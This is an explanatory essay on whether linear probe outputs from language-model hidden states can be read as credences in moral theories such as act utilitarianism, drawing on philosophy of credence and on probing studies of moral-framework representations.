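# Whether graded probe activations can be interpreted as credences over moral theories

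## Probes, credences and moral theories

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers before it produces a reply. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from those numbers. Given a passage about a moral choice, for example, a probe for utilitarianism returns a score between 0 and 1. The score looks much like a degree of belief, which philosophers call a credence. Whether it can be interpreted as one depends on how probes work and on what it is to have a credence in a moral theory.

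### Hidden states and layers

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein 2024) explains for non-specialists how a language model predicts the next token. The model first splits a prompt such as "New Orleans is in" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through many layers of computation. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to move information from earlier tokens to later ones, then runs each token's vector through a small neural network. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token, which should be high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana".

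The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. In a real model it has thousands of entries, and researchers often call these numbers activations. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) writes the step as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + block_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}),

where block_ℓ is the computation at layer ℓ. The vector keeps the same length throughout, so a researcher can put the same question to any layer. The answers differ. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on moral scenarios at every layer of Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy on commonsense morality climbed steadily with depth, while accuracy on deontology, the family of theories built on duties and rules, peaked around layer 30 and then levelled off.

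Researchers must also choose which tokens to take a probe's input from. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the hidden state at a sentence's last token, whereas *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) averages over all the tokens.

### The linear probe

A probe is a separate, much smaller model. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in 2016. They trained one classifier on each layer's activations and left the original network unchanged, as *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) recounts. The probe receives only the hidden state, not the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to inferring whether someone believes a claim from only a brain scan taken while they consider it.

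For a label with two values, 1 and 0, the usual probe is a logistic one:

P(y=1|h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, y is the label, w is a vector of the same length as h, and b is a single number. Multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adding the results gives w·h. Geometrically, w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and b shifts the zero point.

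Suppose a toy model's hidden states have only two entries. If h = (1.2, −0.5), w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.1, then w·h + b = 1.2 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.85. This is the projection, or logit, which has no upper or lower limit. The function σ maps it to a probe probability between 0 and 1, in this case σ(0.85), or about 0.70.

The probability always rises with the projection, but not at a constant rate. A projection of 0 gives 0.50, a projection of 2 gives 0.88, and a projection of 4 gives 0.98, so the first step of two units adds 0.38 and the next adds only 0.10. Two probes can also give every text the same label but different probabilities, because the length of w affects the probability without affecting the classification. Multiplying w and b by three in the toy example keeps every text on the same side of the 0.50 line, but raises the probability for this one from 0.70 to 0.93.

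Training determines the length of w. The researcher collects labelled texts, runs the model on them, records the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until the probe gives the correct labels high probability on average. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* adds a penalty, α‖w‖², that grows with the length of w, and tunes its strength α on a separate set of examples. A stronger penalty shortens w and tends to pull the probabilities towards the middle. Some of the difference between 0.70 and 0.93 may therefore come from how the researcher fitted the probe.

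When there are several labels, researchers can replace σ with a softmax function, which turns one projection per label into probabilities that add up to 1. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) does this for five personality traits. Xu and colleagues instead trained an independent logistic probe for each moral framework, so the outputs for utilitarianism and deontology need not add up to 1.

High probe accuracy shows that a simple classifier can recover the label from the hidden state. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that the model may not rely on that information when it predicts text. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's hidden states while it runs and observing how its output changes. The vector is often the direction w that a probe has found.

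### Credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, a claim that can be true or false. It ranges from 0, for certainty that the proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. Someone may have a high credence that the shop is open and a low credence that the rain will hold off. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, counts credence among the belief-like attitudes and distinguishes these from feelings towards the proposition and from how well justified it is. For example, a person can have high credence in a theory she finds repellent.

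Most philosophers who work with credences hold that they should obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states these laws for a set of possibilities of which exactly one must hold. No possibility gets a negative credence, the credences add up to 1, and the credence in any broader proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. So someone who gives 0.1 to snow tomorrow, 0.3 to rain and 0.6 to dry weather should give 0.4 to wet weather. If she then learns that it will be too warm for snow, a further rule for updating on evidence requires her to drop snow to 0 and scale up the rest in proportion, to one third for rain and two thirds for dry weather.

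Credence is also connected to action. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* (1998) describes a person's degree of belief in a proposition as a measure of her willingness to act on it to satisfy her preferences. On a simple version of this connection, an agent with credence 0.75 in a claim will pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. If she also has credence 0.30 in the claim's negation, which violates the laws just given, she will pay up to $30 for the opposite ticket. Buying both tickets at those prices costs her $105 and returns $100 whether or not the claim is true.

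The link between credence and choice is looser than the example suggests, because we can infer a person's credence from a choice only if we already know what that person wants. Someone who loathes gambling may refuse a cheap bet on a claim she is nearly certain is true. Two people may both give rain a credence of 0.3, and only one of them may take an umbrella, because she is carrying a manuscript.

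Herrmann and Levinstein argue that the betting method fails outright for a language model, because the model cannot receive a payment and it is unclear whether it would care about one. But researchers have complete access to the model's internal states, so they propose looking there for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its reply. Such a representation must meet their requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

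### Two theories and a promise

A moral theory is a general account of what makes acts right or wrong. Suppose a woman has promised to spend the afternoon helping a friend move house. On the way, she meets a stranded stranger who will need help all afternoon and whom nobody else will help. Helping the stranger would do somewhat more good, even counting the friend's inconvenience and disappointment.

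Under act utilitarianism, the right act is the available one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally. The promise matters only through its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) names Bentham and Sidgwick among the consequentialists who trace the wrong of breaking a promise to the expectations it betrays. The description of this case already includes that harm, and favouring the stranger still produces more welfare, so she should break the promise.

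Kantian deontology starts from the requirement to act only on principles that one could also will as universal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains how Kant derives two kinds of duty from it. A perfect duty allows no exception for what one happens to want. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, requires action sometimes and to some extent. Kant's own example of a perfect duty to others concerns a promise made with no intention of keeping it, whereas the woman's promise was sincere. On a strict and common reading, the duty also covers sincere promises, so she must keep her word and can fulfil the duty to help on another day.

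There are other moral theories besides these two. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross considers someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose and could instead help the victims of an accident. He thinks it is right to break the promise because the duty to relieve distress is more pressing in these circumstances than the separate duty to keep promises, not because breaking it does more good. So someone who advises breaking a promise is not necessarily a utilitarian, since Ross would sometimes give the same advice.

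A person who does not know which of these theories is correct is morally uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* distinguishes moral uncertainty from uncertainty about morally relevant facts. The woman might wonder whether the stranger will be stuck all afternoon, which better information could settle. Even if she knew every such fact, she could still wonder whether promises bind when breaking them does more good.

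Suppose someone has credence 0.70 in act utilitarianism, which favours breaking a particular promise, and 0.30 in Kantian deontology, which favours keeping it. If the right policy is to obey the theory she finds most credible, she should break the promise. Several philosophers hold that she should instead maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is the average of how strongly each theory favours an act, weighted by her credence in that theory. If breaking the promise is better than keeping it by 1 unit under utilitarianism and worse by 5 units under Kantian deontology, the expected difference is 0.70 × 1 − 0.30 × 5 = −0.80, so she should keep it. This calculation puts both theories on one scale, and philosophers dispute whether such a scale exists. Even so, someone fairly confident of utilitarianism could reasonably do what it forbids.

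### A reading of 0.70

Now suppose a user describes the woman's situation to a language model and asks whether she should break the promise to help the stranger. A researcher takes the hidden state at the last token of the question and applies a "utilitarianism" probe. The projection is 0.85 and the probe probability is 0.70.

Taken literally, 0.70 is the probe's estimate that the text belongs with the training examples labelled "utilitarianism". What that tells anyone about the model depends on which property of the hidden state the label followed in training. There are at least four candidates:

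- The text is about welfare. The prompt mentions need and help, and the hidden state carries information about the topic. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* trains probes of this type for other concepts, with prompts that evoke the concept as positive examples and similar prompts that omit it as negative ones. Researchers commonly interpret a probe's output as the strength with which a layer represents a concept, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes. An essay attacking utilitarianism would presumably score high on such a probe too.
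- The utilitarian verdict favours the act. A convinced Kantian can work out that act utilitarianism recommends breaking this promise, and a model might represent the same fact. The number could even be a degree of confidence, but confidence about what the theory implies in this case.
- Welfare counts for much. This is moral weight: how much a kind of consideration matters in a verdict. Someone certain that Ross is right gives welfare a good deal of weight and has no credence in utilitarianism at all. Someone certain of a theory that values both welfare and beauty might weight them at 0.70 and 0.30 without being uncertain about anything.
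- The model is 70 per cent confident that act utilitarianism is true. The remaining 0.30 then has to cover every rival theory, Kant's and Ross's included.

Only the last of these is a credence in a moral theory. Xu and colleagues treat a probe's confidence as a sign that a hidden state resembles the training examples, and they are careful not to claim direct access to the model's own uncertainty.

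In the promise case all four could hold at once, so the single number is hard to interpret. Other prompts help distinguish them. If the friend's need becomes greater than the stranger's, the text is as much about welfare as before, but utilitarianism now favours keeping the promise. If the user asks about a chess opening instead, the text is no longer about welfare, but a person who was 70 per cent confident of utilitarianism would have no reason to change her mind.

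## What would make an internal state a credence

Whether a probe activation of 0.70 could be a credence depends partly on what credences are. Some philosophers think a credence is a pattern in an agent's choices, while others think it is a state inside the agent that helps produce those choices. A probe reads a model's internal states, so how much it could find out about the model's credences depends on which account is right.

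### Credence as a pattern of choices

Bruno de Finetti identified a degree of belief with the bets a person will accept. Frank Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability* (1926) works from preferences more generally. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting outcome B for certain and a gamble that yields a better outcome A if p is true and a worse outcome C if p is false. If u measures how much she values each outcome and she maximises expected value, her credence c in p satisfies

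u(B) = c · u(A) + (1 − c) · u(C), so c = (u(B) − u(C)) / (u(A) − u(C)).

If A is worth 10 to her, B is worth 7 and C is worth nothing, then c is 0.70. An observer doesn't start out knowing these values, but Ramsey's method recovers them from her other preferences, so her choices alone are enough to work out both what she wants and what she believes.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) summarises a later theorem of this kind by Leonard Savage. In Savage's theory, an act is a function that gives an outcome for each possible state of the world, and the agent's preferences among acts must satisfy certain axioms. One axiom is transitivity, which requires that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she prefers tea to water. If all the axioms hold, an observer can represent her as maximising expected utility with a unique credence function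 and utilities that are unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

The theorem shows that she chooses as if she had these credences, but not whether anything in her head corresponds to them. In his 1929 postscript *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his earlier psychological reading of credences and treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

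This method is hard to apply to moral theories. A bet on act utilitarianism never pays out, because no event settles whether the theory is true. An observer would have to infer the agent's credences from its choices between acts that the theories rank differently, and to do that would need to know how much the agent thinks is at stake according to each theory.

Interpretationists start from behaviour too, but they consider all of it together. On the view that David Lewis and Donald Davidson developed, an interpreter looks for the whole set of beliefs and desires that makes best sense of what an agent does and says. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures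 could qualify, and that the view does not require consciousness or intelligence. In Goldstein and Lederman's (2025) version, the hypothesis that the system is rational and has those particular beliefs and desires must predict its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turn this definition into a test and report that a single inferred degree of belief predicts the most capable models' answers to many differently worded prompts.

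An interpreter also needs some assumption about what the agent is likely to believe. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Lewis thought we should ascribe to an agent even the errors we would have made with its evidence and training. A language model's training text presumably includes good defences of utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and their rivals. A reader with only that background would probably end up unsure which theory was right, so even before looking at any probe, an interpreter who followed Lewis would have some reason to expect the model's credence to be divided among them.

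Suppose two models make the same choices in every situation, but a probe returns 0.70 on one and 0.20 on the other. For an interpretationist, or anyone who defines credence by preference, the models have the same credences, so at least one of the readings is wrong. The probe could still be useful, as a barometer is for forecasting rain, but it can only indicate the credence, because the pattern of choices determines what the credence is.

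### Credence as an inner state

On a functional-role account, a credence is an inner state with certain typical causes and effects. Dark clouds raise a person's credence in rain and a clear sky lowers it. If her credence is high and she wants to stay dry, she will typically take an umbrella. A credence in act utilitarianism would work in a similar way. It should fall when someone considers a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one person for his organs, at least if she thinks the case counts against the theory. A good reply to that objection should raise it again. If she wants to do what is right, a higher credence should make her more inclined towards acts that produce more welfare.

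A persuasive attack on utilitarianism could distinguish a credence in the theory from a state that only tracks whether utilitarianism is the topic. While a model reads the attack, the credence should drop and the other state should stay high.

Keeling and Street distinguish mentalists, for whom credences are real psychological states that combine with utilities to explain behaviour, from behaviourists, for whom credences are formal constructs derivable from preferences. They think that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean something like the mentalist's credences. Researchers often say that a model's confidence gives insight into its processing, which a construct derived from choices could not do. They mean a state that does in a model what credence does in a person, not one that merely resembles credence, even though the model runs on silicon and the person on neurons.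 Keeling and Street point out that the simplest way to make sense of this is functionalism, the view that a mental state is a functional state of a system, whatever the system is made of. Someone can accept functionalism about credences without accepting it about conscious experience.

If this account is right, the probed state could itself be the credence. To be a credence, it would have to represent a claim, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions from informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation (the last explain what a state represents by its function). But someone can represent the claim that utilitarianism is true without believing it, such as when they doubt it, hope for it or just follow an argument about it.

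Philosophers also disagree about whether the degree of a credence belongs to the attitude or to its content. On the traditional view, someone with high credence in rain has a strong attitude whose content is that it will rain. Some philosophers put the degree in the content instead, so that she believes that rain is probable. On their view, a probe that measures how strongly a model represents "utilitarianism is true" measures the wrong thing. It should instead detect a representation of "utilitarianism is 70 per cent likely", which might be no stronger or weaker than a representation of "utilitarianism is 20 per cent likely".

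Eriksson and Hajek, in *What are degrees of belief?*, reject definitions of credence in terms of betting or preference, including those of de Finetti, Ramsey and Lewis. One difficulty for such definitions is that a person who had stopped caring about anything would have no preferences, yet she might still think rain likely. Eriksson and Hajek propose treating degree of belief as a primitive concept that gets its role from our best theory of rational belief and decision. Similarly, a kitchen scale measures mass, but nobody needs to define mass as what kitchen scales show.

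No definition settles whether a hidden state measured by a probe is a credence. A researcher would have to show that treating the state as a credence lets the theory of rational belief and decision explain what the model does. In practice, that evidence would look much like the evidence for a functional role.

### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein set this dispute aside. They accept that on many accounts belief needs no inner representation, but their reason for looking inside the model is practical, since betting methods fail on it. Their four criteria identify representations that it would be fruitful to treat as beliefs, and a representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

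The first criterion is accuracy. If models have beliefs, true beliefs should help explain why they perform so well. A representation that marks most settled facts correctly could be part of that explanation. If it is often wrong and the model performs well anyway, something else must explain the performance. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein propose measuring accuracy with a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives an agent the best expected score only if she reports her actual credence. One such rule, the Brier score, penalizes a credence by its squared distance from the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false), so a credence of 0.70 receives a penalty of 0.09 if the claim is true and 0.49 if it is false.

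They considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true, since a researcher could train the model on misleading evidence. But it is hard to say which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the good text on the internet.

Coherence requires that the numbers obey the laws of probability and stay the same when a claim is reworded. The method must also extend to compound claims, so if it works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author", it should work on the two joined by "and". Standard theories of rational belief impose requirements like these, and there is also a practical reason for them, since a measurement that changes with the phrasing is unreliable. Herrmann and Levinstein had found a failure of this kind in earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) had trained probes to detect true statements, using sentences without negations.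 When the test set included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

Uniformity means that one way of decoding the representation works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Researchers most want to know what a model believes where they don't know the answer themselves, and they can use a probe there only if the model represents truth in the same way as in the subjects where the probe was trained. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth with a different mechanism for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They also cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark (2023),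 who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ from the direction for negated statements about cities.

Finally, the model must use the representation as a belief when producing its output, because beliefs guide action in everyday psychology and decision theory. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model to judge statements true or false, altering the candidate representation partway through the computation, and checking how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. Such tests are easier for grammar, where changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should make the model predict "is" next instead of "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because honest and deceptive agents both benefit from true beliefs but say different things.

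Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether to add a requirement about how beliefs change over time. This is a significant gap for a functional-role account, because responding to evidence is half of the role.

### Moral theories without agreed labels

Testing for accuracy requires claims whose truth value researchers already know. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this excludes much of philosophy, and they give "humans have free will" as one example of an unusable test sentence. "Act utilitarianism is true" is unusable for the same reason, and some philosophers doubt that moral claims are true or false at all. The labels for a utilitarianism probe record how somebody classified a text, so even if the probe predicts them very well, its success provides no evidence about whether the model is right about utilitarianism.

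If researchers used only moral claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that it is wrong to torture someone for amusement, a model could score perfectly whatever its credences in moral theories. Utilitarians, Kantians and followers of Ross nearly all accept that claim.

A more promising approach is to establish accuracy on non-moral statements first. Researchers could train a probe to separate true from false statements about geography, arithmetic and history, confirm that it works on new examples, and then apply it to the sentence "Act utilitarianism is true". Unlike a probe trained on texts labelled "utilitarian", this one would be trained to detect truth. The result would be informative only if the model represents truth in ethics as it does in geography, and nobody can check that directly without the missing labels. Marks and Tegmark's result is discouraging, because adding "not"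 to sentences about cities looks like a much smaller change than moving from cities to moral theories.

Applying the probe to moral theories raises a further problem. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that many properties coincide with truth on any usable set of settled facts, such as being true and believed by most Westerners. A probe trained on those facts might have learned to detect wide acceptance. This would hardly matter in geography, but for a contested moral theory, acceptance and truth can easily diverge. Adding popular misconceptions to the training set would help separate the two, though researchers cannot list in advance every property that coincides with truth.

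Coherence can be tested without labels. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. Likewise, credence in act utilitarianism and credence in its negation should add up to 1, and credence that some form of consequentialism is true should be at least as high as credence in act utilitarianism.

Coherence isn't enough to make an internal state a credence, because states other than beliefs can be coherent too. Suppose a model's training data includes the work of 100 moral philosophers, of whom 30 are act utilitarians, 45 are Kantians and 25 follow Ross. If the model stores those proportions as 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, they add up to 1, and the share who are either utilitarians or Kantians is 0.75, as the probability laws require. These numbers are coherent even though they record other people's opinions.

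Testing whether the model uses the representation would help with this case, because a model might store the proportions and never act on them. But the test would not rule out every state that isn't a credence. If a representation of how much welfare matters guides the model's choices, altering it will also change those choices, even though it is a moral weight rather than a credence.

So none of the remaining criteria can replace accuracy on its own, but together they could make a decent case that a state is a credence. If a representation marked truth across many settled subjects, stayed coherent over the moral theories, and changed the model's choices in ways that depended on what each theory implies, it would be difficult to explain as a record of popular opinion or as a moral weight. Most of that case would rest on the first property, uniformity, however, and the existing evidence on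 it is not encouraging.

### Keeling and Street's doubts

Keeling and Street ask what researchers mean when they attribute credences to language models, whether such credences exist, and whether current methods could detect them. On the first question, they think researchers mean the attributions literally. The attributions cannot just be shorthand for next-token probabilities, since researchers attribute credences in propositions about films, science and much else. Researchers also want more than well-calibrated numbers. Several say they want models to report their own confidence honestly, and they worry that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a well-calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if they think the model has an underlying confidence to report.

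Keeling and Street find the evidence that models have credences inconclusive. The best argument they see is an inference to the best explanation. If a model can navigate a simulated environment and then describe it, perhaps it can do so because it has degrees of confidence about the layout. But statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. They also count successful truth probes as some evidence that models have some kind of attitude towards propositions, with two reservations.

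The attitudes might be desires rather than beliefs. If the strength of a model's desires about propositions happened to correlate with truth, a probe could predict truth from the desires. This worry is more pressing for moral theories, because developers train models to favour some kinds of conduct over others. An internal state that is stronger when the model processes utilitarian material could be closer to approval than to belief. Even a belief-like state might not be graded in the right way. A credence pairs a proposition with a degree of confidence, but a model might mark claims only as true or false.

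Keeling and Street's doubts about detection concern three methods other than probing. When a model reports its confidence in words, chance affects which report it produces. Asking many times and counting the answers deals with that, but the counts depend on settings the user chooses, such as temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax. Keeling and Street suggest fixing T at its value in training, usually 1, but add that removing this distortion would not explain why the counts should reflect credences.

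A version of the temperature problem arises with probes. Tripling the toy probe's weights, which raised its output from 0.70 to 0.93, has the same effect as setting T to one third. A researcher can choose the weights that best predict the training labels, but the resulting outputs may not match the model's confidence.

The remaining method uses the model's probability for answering "Yes", but such probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach to propositions. Keeling and Street try several principles for deriving credences from token probabilities. Suppose a model that has to say whether act utilitarianism is true gives 0.50 to "Yes" and its synonyms, 0.20 to "No" and its synonyms, 0.20 to "perhaps", and 0.10 to irrelevant tokens. Adding up the affirmative tokens gives 0.50, but the irrelevant tokens then count against the theory for no good reason. Dividing by the total for "Yes"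 and "No" gives 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71, but this ignores "perhaps", which expresses a sensible attitude to a disputed theory. There is no obvious way to combine the probability of saying "perhaps" with the degree of confidence that "perhaps" expresses. Rewording the question can also change all of these numbers.

A probe does not read output tokens, so it avoids the choice among synonyms. It still needs a principle connecting the number it produces to a proposition, and training it on labelled texts does not supply one.

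### The argument premise by premise

Someone who reads the probe's 0.70 as a credence of 0.70 in act utilitarianism is relying on five premises:

1. **The output tracks a state of the model.** The output depends on the hidden state by construction, so this has to mean something stronger. It must rise and fall with a definite feature of the model's processing, and not with accidents of the probe's training set. Probes trained on different samples of similar text should roughly agree.
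2. **The state concerns the truth of a moral theory.** Its content must be that act utilitarianism is true, not that a text is about welfare or that utilitarianism favours some act.
3. **The number is on a probability scale.** It is not enough that higher outputs go with more confidence. In the promise case, where breaking the promise was better by 1 unit under utilitarianism and worse by 5 under Kantian deontology, a credence of 0.70 favoured keeping it. If the rescaled probe's 0.93 were the credence, the expected difference would be 0.93 × 1 − 0.07 × 5 = 0.58, and she should break it.
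4. **The state plays a credence's role in choice.** With the model's aims held fixed, a higher value should make it more willing to do what utilitarianism favours, and the effect should depend on how much is at stake under each theory.
5. **It is a state of the right kind.** A value scattered across the network, or one that shifts with every change of prompt, might not be the sort of thing that can be a credence at all.

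These premises can fail separately. The stored proportions of philosophers who accept each theory could satisfy the first and third, and could even influence choices in a model that defers to majority opinion, but they represent what philosophers think. A moral weight could guide choices reliably without representing any theory as true. And a state might concern the right claim but give only a ranking. A researcher could then say that the model became more confident in utilitarianism, but not that its credence was 0.70.

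How much the last two premises matter depends on the account of credence. Both are essential on a functional-role account, because the state itself must play the causal role of a credence. If steering along the probe's direction left every choice unchanged, that would count heavily against calling the probed state a credence. The same result need not be a problem for a view like Ramsey's or Lewis's, on which a model's credences are those that best fit its choices. If the probe's number reliably matched those credences, it would still be a good indicator of them, even if the state it reads played no part in producing the choices.

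## What probes of moral frameworks are trained to detect

Interpreting a probe probability of 0.70 as a credence in act utilitarianism assumes that the probed state concerns whether that theory is true. The name "utilitarianism probe" is weak evidence for this, because researchers tend to name a probe after its training dataset. The training examples are a better guide, since they show what someone must know to label them correctly.

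### The ETHICS probes

Xu and colleagues took their labels from ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 benchmark of short moral scenarios. They trained a separate logistic probe on each of its five subsets, in six models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. They turned each scenario into a question with two answers, A and B, and gave the probe the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

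| Subset | Question in the prompt | What the correct answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is preferable? | Which one is more pleasant |
| Deontology | Should this scenario occur, given this excuse? | Whether the excuse is reasonable |
| Virtue | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? | Whether the trait fits the behaviour |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? | Whether the treatment described is fair |
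| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? | Whether most people would accept the act |

None of these questions is about whether a moral theory is true. The prompts don't even name the theories, because Xu and colleagues worried that telling the model to use deontology would test whether it can follow instructions, and that the word "utilitarian" would lead it to match keywords. Leaving out the names is sensible in a study of how models process moral scenarios, but it also means that nothing in the training data separates a model that accepts utilitarianism from one that rejects it.

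Each example in the utilitarianism subset pairs a pleasant scenario with an unpleasant one. The researchers put each pair in random order and set the label to 1 when the pleasant scenario was option A. Taken literally, a probe probability of 0.70 is an estimate that option A has a 70% chance of being the more pleasant scenario. If option A is the pleasant one, swapping the options changes the correct label from 1 to 0, and a good probe's output should fall. A credence in utilitarianism should not change, because the order of the options has no bearing on whether the theory is true.

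A typical pair might contrast catching a train with missing it. Bentham and Kant would agree about which is more pleasant. Utilitarians need to make such comparisons, but they are distinguished by their further claim that the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare overall. Someone who rejects that claim can still rank thousands of pairs correctly.

The deontology subset has a similar problem. In one item, someone asked to pick up the towels on the bathroom floor replies that there aren't any towels there. The benchmark labels this a reasonable excuse, and nearly any utilitarian would agree.

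In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes' accuracy on their own subsets reached 95 per cent for virtue and 84 per cent for utilitarianism. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes patterns of character more readily than evaluations of outcomes. The balance of the labels could also explain some of the gap. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports that the trait did not apply in about 88 per cent of items sampled from the same virtue subset. If the probes' test set had a similar balance, a classifier that always answered "does not apply" would have scored about 88 per cent without using the hidden state.

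### Transfer and paraphrase

Xu and colleagues also tested each probe on the other four subsets. They reasoned that if a model represented only a general difference between good and bad, a probe trained on one subset should work about equally well on all of them. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy varied across subsets. The deontology probe classified virtue items with an accuracy of 0.67, while the commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice items, which is about chance. The probes also gave highly confident outputs when they failed. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has distinct but overlapping representations for the five frameworks.

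The uneven results may be due as much to the tasks as to the frameworks. A utilitarianism prompt contains a good scenario and a bad one, so the probe has to detect which comes first. A virtue prompt can pair a cruel act with the word "cruel", and the correct answer is then yes even though the act is bad. Probes would transfer unevenly between tasks like these even if the model had only a single good–bad dimension. The figure of 0.67 is also hard to interpret, because if 88 per cent of the labels were the same, always giving that answer would score 0.88.

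The probes' failure to transfer from commonsense to justice is better evidence, since both subsets require a verdict on a single scenario. But the texts still differ in other ways, such as length. Nearly all the scenarios that exceeded the researchers' 512-token limit came from the commonsense subset. The result is therefore some evidence against a single moral dimension, but it doesn't show whether the probes found five moral perspectives or five styles of test question.

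A later experiment favours the second possibility. Xu and colleagues reworded test scenarios without changing their meaning. They report a low correlation between the probe's outputs before and after, but give no figure, and conclude that the probes rely partly on surface wording specific to the benchmark. Steering along the probes' directions also shifted the model's preference between options A and B without making its ethical answers more accurate, as one would expect if the directions partly encode the test's format.

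The probes were more stable when the training sample changed. The researchers retrained the deontology and utilitarianism probes for Llama-3.3-70B five times on resampled data, and a score for how strongly the two probes disagreed correlated at about 0.76 between runs. This somewhat supports the premise that a probe tracks a definite feature of the model's processing rather than an accident of one training set. Together with the paraphrase result, though, it suggests that the probes reliably detect, in part, the wording of the ETHICS dataset.

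### Dividing 100 points among five frameworks

The probe that Huang and colleagues built looks more promising, because its labels are graded and refer to moral theories by name. They gave language models 1,200 scenarios from three benchmarks and asked for four steps of reasoning about each. A separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, then read each step and divided 100 points among five frameworks:

- Kantian deontology
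- Bentham's act utilitarianism
- Aristotelian virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express
- Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject forbid it
- Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from the rules that self-interested agents would agree to in a bargain

A step might receive 40 points for deontology, 30 for utilitarianism, 20 for virtue ethics, 10 for contractualism and none for contractarianism. The researchers trained probes to predict these divisions from the hidden state at the last token of each step, in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. If W is a matrix with one row of weights per framework and b is a list of five numbers, the prediction from a hidden state h is

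ŷ = softmax(Wh + b).

The probe's error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ y_k log(y_k / ŷ_k), where y_k is the share that framework k received and ŷ_k is the share the probe predicted. It is zero when the predicted shares match the true ones. If the true shares are 40/30/20/10/0 and the probe predicts 20 for every framework, the divergence is about 0.33.

At the best layer of each model, the average divergence was 0.123 for Llama and 0.137 for Qwen. The main baseline was a "step prior", which ignores the hidden state and predicts the usual split for that step. The probes' divergence was lower than the step prior's by 22.2 per cent for Llama and 16.8 per cent for Qwen. So the hidden states carry information about the frameworks in a particular piece of reasoning, but the gain is modest. The step prior alone achieves about half of the probes' improvement over an even five-way split.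 The probes identified the framework with the most points 43 per cent of the time at the first step, rising to 63 per cent for Llama and 67 per cent for Qwen at the fourth.

The meaning of the points matters more here than how well the probes predict them. Huang and colleagues had human annotators repeat part of the scoring, and their instructions define 0 as a framework that the text does not invoke and 100 as the only framework it invokes. In one scenario, a famous singer considers giving all her fans a permanent 50 per cent discount. In its third step, GPT-5 weighs cheaper tickets against the livelihoods of the artists and crew, and the scorer gave utilitarianism 50 points and deontology 5. Those scores describe the paragraph fairly, because it is about benefits and harms. But the paragraph contains no claim about whether benefits and harms are all that matters, so a follower of Ross could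 have written it too.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues instructed three models to reason from only one framework. When that framework was contractarianism, it received 53 points on average, up from its usual range of about 9 to 14. Utilitarianism received 76.5 when it was assigned. If the points measured credence, a one-line instruction would have made the models several times more confident in contractarianism. It is much more plausible that the models wrote what the researchers asked for, as a student does when assigned a position to defend.

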